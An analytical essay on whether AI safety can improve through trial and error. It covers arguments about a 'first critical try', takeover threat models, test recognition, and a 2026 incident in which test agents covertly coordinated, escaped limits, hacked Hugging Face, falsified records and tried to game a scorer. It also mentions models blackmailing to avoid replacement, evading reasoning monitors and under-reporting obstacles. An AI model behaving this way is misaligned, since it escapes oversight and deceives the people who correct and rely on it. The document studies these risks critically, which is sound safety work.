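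## The argument that AI must be made safe before the first irrecoverable failure

OpenAI's case for step-by-step safety assumes that people will survive every failure along the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject this assumption in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think people could learn to align even superintelligent AI with enough attempts, but Yudkowsky worries that nobody can go back and try again after AI destroys everything. In a 2022 essay, he guessed that if people could go back four years each time this happened, they would find out which ideas worked within a hundred years.

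### The argument and what it leaves open

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI system that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried.
2. Nobody can fully test how the system behaves when it has that option until it really has it.
3. If it then turns against people, they will not get a second attempt.
4. Complex engineering rarely works the first time in conditions that engineers could not reproduce beforehand, especially if they understand the system poorly.

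In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. Adler notes in a review that they don't predict when this will happen or what technique will lead to it, and that they want people to build superintelligence eventually.

These steps explain why people could not correct a mistake, but not why they would make one. To explain that, the book argues that today's training gives AI systems goals that differ from what developers intend, and that an AI could pursue most such goals better without people in the way. Critics can also reject the claim that any AI could be so powerful. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory and spread across the internet like a virus. Lee doubts it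 could cause human extinction, partly because he doubts that intelligence gives anyone that much power.

The claim about testing is the most distinctive part of the argument. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country, and first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which he could not do in the trial. The trial would still show something about Bob, such as whether he takes bribes, but few people would consider that enough to trust him with an army.

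### Space probes, forts and Newton's laws

Yudkowsky draws most of his engineering examples from space probes, because nobody can reach one to repair it. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. According to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. Yudkowsky argues that a mechanism for correcting errors can itself fail, leaving engineers no better off than if they had never had it. A plan to switch off or retrain a misbehaving AI can fail in the same way.

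However, Viking 1 is a strange choice to show that first attempts fail. It was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and the lander lasted about 25 times as long as its planned 90-day mission.

Yudkowsky uses the Mars Observer probe to show that tests and experience can fall short even when engineers know the relevant science well. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could have put the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not have reproduced those eleven months. Experience with earlier probes had not taught them enough about this one. He also stresses that Chernobyl's designers at least had a written theory of why the reactor should not explode. Adler similarly notes that nuclear engineers know the exact rate of neutron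 multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes that dangerous.

Yudkowsky chose these cases because they failed, so they are as selective a sample as the Wright brothers and Apollo. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, which suggests that "rarely works" is too strong, at least for space probes. But even a one-in-two chance of failure would be a terrible risk to take with everyone's lives.

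He also writes about the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border after the First World War. The French had years of warning and plenty of experience, but when Germany broke through further north in 1940, they had no time to build a better defence. One reader replied that every war is like this for both sides, and that one of them often wins. An AI that tried to take over might also get only one attempt. Whether a single attempt is likely to fail depends on how hard the task is and, in a conflict, on how capable the opponent is.

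Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's laws of motion to show that a very strongly supported theory can fail in new conditions. At the speed of an airliner, Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is accurate to better than one part in a trillion. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the true energy is 3.2 times what the formula predicts. Before Einstein, one of the few hints of trouble was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. In the supplement, they imagine aliens who will destroy the Earth if it fails to complete an interstellar delivery, and a regulator who has to forbid the launch because nobody can explain the discrepancy. But the example involves a leap from ordinary speeds to nearly the speed of light. AI developers move from one model to the next in much smaller steps, so the comparison fits only if some step takes them into very different conditions.

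The remaining comparisons concern how seriously people take a danger. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with American air traffic control, whose accidents lead to reports of nearly two hundred pages, and with NASA, which requires the chance of killing a crew to be no more than 1 in 270. They add that the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million, though Hans Bethe, who did the first calculation, later denied that there was ever such a probability. Anthropic is still building AI, although its head, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

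The institutions held up as models have often fallen short of their own standards, as the midair collision near Washington and the two space shuttle disasters showed. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think copying these institutions would be enough anyway, because they believe no amount of care would let anyone build superintelligence safely with current knowledge.

### Three ways in which trial and error fails

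Even without a sudden leap in capability, people may fail to learn from mistakes they survive. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) says that people will probably be fine if engineers can see what goes wrong with AI and correct it. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on cases where this doesn't work, and describes three.

People may hide problems instead of fixing them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The programmers soon write software that fails silently. Wentworth thinks the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The model can get a better rating by correcting a fault or by making it harder to notice. In a 2017 experiment, for example, a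 simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Suppose a model has 100 serious faults, and raters can see 80 of them. Training removes 36 of the visible faults and changes another 36 into a form the raters miss, so they now see only 8. The number of visible faults has fallen by 90 per cent, but the total has fallen by only 36 per cent, to 64, and 56 of those are hidden, including the 20 that the raters never saw. A developer who tracked only the visible faults would be most confident when their number had become a poor guide to how many faults remained.

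Wentworth considers the objection that companies create such incentives all the time and the world survives. He answers that people have so far had little power to wipe out humanity by accident. A better objection is that organisations can reduce the incentive to hide mistakes, as American aviation did by protecting pilots who reported their own. But a pilot knows what he did wrong, whereas a model may have learned to exploit raters' blind spots without anything like a decision to hide.

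People may also not know what to look for. In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly and the design spreads around the world. It can easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody thought to ask about that. Testing the generator more thoroughly as a power source would not have revealed the danger.

Asking an AI which dangers to look for doesn't fully solve the problem, because people have to be able to judge the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. He could test the powder, but he would be mixing explosives in his own yard on the advice of someone who may be untrustworthy.

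Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but poisoned people, affecting intelligence and aggression in ways that took decades to show. It illustrates delayed harm well but is a weaker example of not knowing what to look for. Petrol companies began selling it in 1923. The next year, lead poisoning killed five workers at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive, and in 1925 several doctors warned of danger to the public. As at Fukushima, part of the problem was that people did not act on a warning. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol for cars, but Algeria, the last country to stop selling it, did so only in 2021.

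The third difficulty is that trial and error improves only what people measure. Wentworth takes this from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback. Someone can learn by trial and error which arguments get Bob to vote for Alice, but not which ones help him decide whether he should, because Bob's vote doesn't reveal whether he chose well. Similarly, a police force can learn to reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. Christiano fears that as AI systems become better at pursuing such measures, people will gradually lose control of society without ever reaching a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. This failure would be irrecoverable, but it would have no first critical try, or at least none that anyone could date.

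Trial and error works better in some fields than in others, however. Airlines learn from failure more easily than hospitals do, and the makers of leaded petrol needed decades to learn. Researchers can also often make a problem easier to learn from. For instance, they can hide a known fault in a model and see whether other researchers find it. Wentworth is right that the remaining danger lies mainly where learning is hardest, but that doesn't mean researchers should spend all their effort there. They may achieve more by making a moderately hard problem visible than by attacking one on which nobody can make progress.

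### What a first critical try does and does not imply

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several claims that people often conflate when they talk about a first critical try. He points out that any action is a critical try if a false assumption would make it disastrous. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water, for example, assumes that it isn't poisoned. If it were, they might not live to learn from the mistake. People drink bottled water without worrying because the assumption is almost certainly true.

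Preventing a disaster from ever happening also means, by definition, preventing it the first time. This applies to asteroids and engineered plagues as much as to AI, so the fact that people could not learn from extinction is not evidence of how likely it is. Carlsmith adds that people can still learn from smaller failures, and that they sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that closely resemble the dangerous ones. He takes the core of the worry to be that AI researchers can't do this, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

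Carlsmith also distinguishes between not knowing whether something is safe and needing skill to make it safe. Suppose nobody can tell whether a new AI system is secretly working against its developers. Ordinary training may never produce such systems, in which case the developers would have been safe without any special skill. Releasing the system would still have been a gamble, because they did not know this.

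There may be several critical tries, since after building one system able to take over, developers could build a more capable one. If each try carried a 10 per cent risk of disaster, people would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved with each try, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving them all, however many there were. Learning would therefore still matter after the first critical try, though most of the danger would come early.

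### Who could take over, and what society could prevent

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI first gains what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could disempower all humans if it tried. Before that moment people are safe because AI can't take over. Afterwards they are safe only if it chooses not to. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage:

| Who has the advantage | What a takeover would require | How hard Carlsmith thinks it is to prevent |
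|---|---|---|
| One AI | It tries, without help from other AIs | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs that can coordinate | They all agree to try together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short period | Each seeks power for its own reasons at about the same time | Harder still, because stopping AIs from communicating would not prevent it |
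| Several AIs acting separately over a long period | The same, spread over more time | Easier than within a short period, because people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks society should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. The obvious way is to have other AIs watch each AI, defend computer networks against it and match any weapons it controls. But the AIs might be able to take over together. People could reduce this danger by relying more on ordinary software and human guards, and by preventing AIs from communicating privately. Carlsmith doubts that this would work for long against highly superintelligent systems whose work people can't follow.

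Having many copies of one model would not spread power in the relevant sense. Carlsmith counts copies as a single AI if they share an origin and work towards the same goals, so a million copies from one company might amount to one very powerful agent.

The danger from AIs that act separately depends on whether something prompts them to act at the same time. Suppose society relies on 20 AI systems and could not recover if at least five were trying to seize power at once. If each has a 1 per cent chance of making an attempt in any year, independently of the others, and people take a month to correct it, the chance that five attempts are under way at any given moment is less than one in 100 billion. But if a war gives each system a 30 per cent chance of making an attempt in the same month, the chance of at least five attempts is about 76 per cent. Carlsmith mentions wars and natural disasters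 as possible triggers. He also says that one AI's attempt could prompt others to join in before people restore control.

### Can earlier attempts teach enough?

Christiano and the alignment researcher Sam Marks have both argued that talk of a first critical try understates what people can learn beforehand. A reader quotes their remarks in the comments on *Irretrievability*. Marks suggests that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers a chance to respond. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but denies that enough of that knowledge will carry over to stronger ones.

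Early attempts at a takeover could be especially informative. Carlsmith notes that AI systems' chance of success may rise gradually, with no sharp moment at which they become able to take over. A misaligned AI that tries as soon as it has a 10 per cent chance will fail, and so give people a warning, nine times out of ten, but one that waits for a 95 per cent chance will fail only one time in 20. An AI has a reason not to wait if it expects its developers to retrain or replace it soon. But a patient AI would give no warning while it waited, and even a failed attempt might kill many people.

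*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it. Their argument doesn't strictly need a sudden jump in capability. Gradual improvements might eventually make AI able to take over, just as gradual improvements to aircraft eventually made it possible to fly across the Atlantic. Gradual progress would still help, because the last system unable to take over would closely resemble the first one able to, except in the options open to it.

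*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a way to avoid any large leap. People would only need to align an AI about as capable as themselves, which would then align a slightly more capable successor, and so on. A system that can do year-long research tasks might train one that can do two-year tasks by giving it forecasting problems from the past and withholding the answers. Because the first system would have the answers, it could grade work that it could not have done itself.

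The weakness of this plan is that small errors might build up. If each generation passes on its alignment 99 per cent of the time, the chance that it survives 30 generations is 74 per cent. At 90 per cent, it is only 4 per cent. The essay argues that partly aligned systems would correct faults in their successors, so alignment would improve over the generations. That is possible, but a commenter points out that Claude still cheats on some one-hour programming tasks, so models don't yet reliably do this kind of work honestly. There is also no known answer to check against when the question is whether a successor is secretly misaligned, as there is with historical forecasts. The essay's more modest conclusion, that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, seems fair.

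Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any such plan, whether to use AIs to police one another or to shut a system down at the first sign of trouble, has to work the first time it matters. Adler is torn, because he thinks it should be possible to make a plan more robust but would not want to bet everyone's life on it. The reply is weaker than it seems, because every safeguard has to work the first time people need it. The containment building at Three Mile Island had to, and it largely worked. A plan's chances depend on whether people can test the parts of its safeguards in advance, and whether several safeguards would fail for the same reason.

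### When a system can recognise a test

All these replies rely on evidence from systems that can't yet take over, and that evidence may mislead if a system behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without misbehaving. If it treats them all as real, its developers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 such situations. If it recognises 99 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, the developers can learn only from the other 30, and the true rate could be as high as 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, they learn nothing about how it behaves outside tests.

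Current models sometimes recognise tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test, according to *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another page of the book's supplement. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model had the chance to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so several times as often when it wrote that the situation was real as when it wrote that it was a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test made the model behave better, since a model inclined to refuse may also be more likely to remark that the situation looks contrived. Stronger evidence came later that year, when Anthropic suppressed another model's internal signs of recognising a test and it misbehaved somewhat more often.

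These results show that models can behave better in tests than elsewhere, but not that current models are hiding a plan to take over. Many tests are easy to recognise because researchers write them with implausible details. Researchers could make tests more realistic by basing them on records of real use.

The most important test, which is whether an AI would take over if it could, will be harder to make realistic. Developers could try to convince an AI that it has the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would only test an AI that is easy enough to fool, and that being told about a weapon differs from having built one and understood it in detail. They also reject a proposal to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations, so that it never knows whether it has reached the real world. They argue that a superintelligent AI could find out, for example by making a clever trade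 on the stock market and watching a billion human trades respond in ways that would be very hard to fake. They may be right about superintelligence, but a somewhat weaker system might remain unsure, and a small chance of being caught could be enough to deter it.

Interpretability would let developers rely less on a model's behavior. One commenter on *Irretrievability* places much of their remaining hope in interpretability because it could reveal a dangerous system before it acts and turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of how an AI thinks could let researchers predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But they think an AI's mind is likely to change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and researchers would have tested their theory only on earlier minds.

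## How AI developers learn from failure now, and how fast safety is improving

Driverless cars can kill people but can't take over the world, so engineers can keep learning after a failure. The cars' failures are also easy to count. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of self-driving vehicles, and the companies know how far those vehicles drove. No comparable data exist on how often frontier AI models fail.

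### Driverless cars

The best figures come from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 99 per cent. They also had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (87 to 99 per cent).

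The first interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. The study provides almost no evidence about deaths alone, because at the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over that distance. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are less deadly than the average driver. That average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat.

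These figures compare Waymo with human drivers, but they don't show that Waymo is improving. An earlier paper by the same group, based on 7.1 million miles, found that Waymo had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's website gave the same figure after 127 million miles. The company had since moved into new cities and the method of comparison had changed, so its software may well have improved. Still, even in the area of AI with the best data, where the safety advantage is large and probably real, there is no measured halving time.

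Waymo's recalls show how quickly a fix can spread. In December 2023 one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was under tow at an odd angle. A few minutes later a second Waymo car misjudged the pickup's path in the same way and hit it too. Every car in the fleet had the fault because they all ran the same software, but this also meant that Waymo could correct them all with the same update. It did so within about a month, and then filed a formal recall of 444 vehicles.

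A fast update may not fix the problem. In 2025, Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed the software and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, but the school district recorded more violations after the company said it had made the change.

Learning also depends on companies telling the truth. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits that month, partly for withholding information, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report. Cruise changed its software within weeks of the crash, but winning back regulators' trust was much slower. General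 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

For frontier models, the best evidence about how developers learn from failures comes from one well-documented case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began while OpenAI was testing its models on 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Some of the exercises turned out to be impossible. Many agents that got stuck found ways to leave one another messages, although each was supposed to be working alone, and then looked for help on the internet.

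*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway, while a few refused.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and within days the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging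 Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI's own alarm came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It was about strange activity inside OpenAI, where the agents had gone on to take control of a group of research computers. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible for the break-in when it asked for its credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been.

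OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which might have caught the agents earlier, but it wasn't using it on these tests. It had also left out the instructions and controls that surround the models its customers use. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor that could exceed 100. So the same model can be far more dangerous in a laboratory than when customers use it, and an accident rate measured among customers wouldn't reflect that danger.

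### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers and published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own analysis. The two reports were 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This was quick compared with airline crash investigations, which often take a year or more.

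The outside investigators had much less freedom than aviation accident investigators. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrating on the events of 7–13 July. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned corrections. They could therefore describe what the agents did that week, but not why the company had missed warnings since May. The investigators of the Washington collision, by contrast, put most of the responsibility on the regulator.

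OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. It was brave of them to admit this, but this influence is a reason not to rely on invitations.

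OpenAI became more open as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still objected to calling the work independent on such terms, and wanted OpenAI to allow the access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has.

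The accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Hugging Face's investigators also thought an agent was looking for solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They already had answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers.

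Hundreds of agents may have acted for several reasons, and the best way to prevent the behavior depends on the reason. Hiding the solutions better would help if the agents were looking for them. If they were instead trying to satisfy an imaginary check on an impossible task, training them to stop and report that the task is broken would help more.

### What changed, and what happened again

OpenAI has done both kinds of work. Besides the wider monitoring described earlier, it is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. It has also set clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

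A similar failure happened in September, when another model in training reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it quickly, but according to IBTimes UK, California's complaint against the company alleges that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI says someone began reviewing the alert within three minutes. These accounts could both be true, because reviewing an alert doesn't stop the run. If the allegation is true and the alert counted as severe, the response took about four times as long as OpenAI's new rule allows.

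OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. This shortens the time between deciding to stop a model and stopping it, but most of the delay in September may have been in making that decision. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to stop a model automatically.

It is harder to tell how often agents have escaped their limits since July, because many incidents became known long after they happened. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported on 16 September that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting problems. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).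 Some of these notices probably concerned events before the July attack, so we can't conclude from them that the corrections failed.

In November OpenAI described a different kind of failure, in which one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI is unsure of the cause but suspects training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure created a new danger, as the bomber circling over the radar in Greenland did.

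None of the later failures that OpenAI had disclosed by late November seems to have matched the July attack in scale, which is some evidence of learning. But OpenAI's 11-day halt after the September escape may also have helped by reducing use. Without knowing how many hours its agents ran each month, we can't tell how much of any improvement came from better safeguards and how much from less use.

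Other companies had similar trouble. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, a model downloaded user data and deleted records from a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. A shared system for reporting test failures might have helped other companies avoid the same mistake.

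### Reporting laws and the aviation model

Three laws require, or will soon require, AI developers to report serious failures. The table compares them with how the United States handles airline accidents.

| System | Who receives the report | Deadline | Who investigates | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No dedicated investigator | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
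| EU AI Act, duty in force since August 2025 | European AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The AI Office can demand information and test models | No routine report on each case |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | No dedicated investigator | Yearly reports |
| US aviation | NTSB | Immediately | NTSB, independent of airlines and the FAA | A full report on each major accident |

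The definitions leave gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would apparently count only if it met the second definition. The European code fits the attack better because it requires a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. However, the EU's duties apply to models that companies put on the market, so they may not cover a model used only for internal research.

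Companies also have to decide whether a strange event is an incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach promptly after tracing it to its own agents, but it saw its agents' unwanted activity on a wiki as more of the misalignment it had already described in its research, according to SiliconANGLE. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by mid-November but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of the events reported to investigators were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. But if a company's count can be 27 or more than 80 depending on what it chooses to disclose, outsiders can't use such counts to measure improvement.

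The laws differ most from aviation in who investigates. In September, 25 attorneys general asked Congress for government-led investigations with direct access to company records and public findings, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). METR says investigators should be able to run the models, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining models without particular data to see whether the bad behaviour disappears. This would be an unusually strong test of a cause, since air crash investigators can't rerun a crash with differently trained pilots.

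Aviation's methods may not work as well for AI, for several reasons. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can sometimes edit the record of what it did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of them. And publishing a full account of how an AI broke into a computer system could help others do the same, a risk that doesn't arise with a report on a faulty aircraft valve.

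Hospitals copied aviation's system of incident reporting, but Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both industries, argued in a 2016 article that health services had focused on collecting many reports instead of investigating and acting on the important ones. OpenAI had a similar problem in May. Somebody had seen the behaviour, but the information did not lead to action, so a law that only created another place to send reports would not have helped.

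Confidential reporting may transfer better. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but it creates nothing like NASA's confidential scheme for pilots, which covers the whole industry. California is suing OpenAI over incidents that the company itself acknowledged to investigators, which might lead other companies to look less hard for their own failures. But leniency alone doesn't make companies honest, since Cruise concealed information before it faced any penalty.

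### Is AI getting safer, and how fast?

Nobody publishes an accident rate for frontier AI. The closest substitute is a count of reported losses of control by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. It found 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days ending on 7 August 2026, up from a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. If agents did at least 8 per cent more work per day in those 30 days than in March, which seems likely, reported incidents per hour of work fell. But the Hugging Face attack probably made people more willing to report incidents, and nobody has a good figure for how many hours agents worked.

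The most encouraging data series measures how hard it is to defeat a model's safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question of a certain kind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one.

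That is a fortyfold increase in effort, an improvement that would have taken airlines about half a century. But the figure comes from two models and one kind of misuse, and AISI found that safeguards varied greatly between models. It also broke the safeguards of every system it tested. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle for a casual user but not for a determined group, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating that work.

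Developers also compare misbehaviour in successive models. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its monitor detected signs of deception in 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8 per cent for o3, a model released about four months earlier. The conversations were typical of real use, which makes this better evidence than an artificial test. At that pace, the rate would halve about every three months, but two points can't establish a trend, and OpenAI designed both the model and the monitor.

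Training can reduce misbehaviour even faster within a single model. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking in a set of tests from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which accounted for part of the fall.

The 2026 models make these improvements look less secure. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system and unauthorised communication between agents both became more frequent as training went on, and the training was rewarding some of this behaviour. Average deception in chats may have fallen between 2025 models, but a more dangerous kind of misbehaviour was rising within a single training run a year later.

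On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved because that model didn't reliably stay within its limits. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* goes through the safety results OpenAI published with the new model. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

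Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the dangers grow with capability and tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. His point about danger is strong, since a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves. His point about tests is plausible but hard to measure. Either way, these results do not show the steady fall that would justify extrapolating a halving time.

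The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 can support either side. Tests found a fault and OpenAI gave up a planned release because of it, which is an example of anticipation. But the fault also meant that a newer model was less controllable than OpenAI needed. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have described the same problem in unreleased models, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). These are anonymous accounts rather than measurements, but they come from both companies.

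### Could AI speed up the corrections?

If AI can do safety research, faults might disappear faster than they have in other industries. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems acting as researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. This is direct evidence that AI can do one part of learning from failure, which is finding a correction once somebody has identified the fault.

The study provides less evidence about the rest of the loop. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a remedy in its monitoring software but failed to apply it. Automated researchers also need a score that shows whether a correction worked, and the agents in July put enormous effort into fooling a scorer. Because the study began with ten known failures, it can't show how many unknown ones remain, or whether a correction removes a fault or only makes it harder to see.

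A useful test would be to give automated researchers models with faults that another team had hidden, then check the corrected models in situations the researchers had never seen. If the faults did not reappear, and this held for newer models too, it would be much stronger evidence that corrections can keep pace with AI development.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

Even a steady improvement in safety scores might reflect greater general ability rather than progress in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on ordinary tests of ability into a single capability score for each model, then compared it with the models' scores on safety tests. Several popular safety tests correlated closely with capability. One was TruthfulQA, which uses questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A more knowledgeable model will usually do better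 on this test, whether or not it is more honest. A developer could therefore report progress in safety without having done any safety research.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak describes safety and alignment as capabilities themselves, so he would not find their overlap with other capabilities surprising. A model needs some ability to understand what people want before it can do it, but the same ability can help it get around restrictions. GPT-6.1 is a counterexample to the idea that safety simply comes with capability, since OpenAI held it back while weaker models remained on sale. The most informative safety tests are probably those on which a more capable model does not automatically do better, such as whether it stops when it can finish a task only by breaking a rule.

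### Less time, and no single outcome to count

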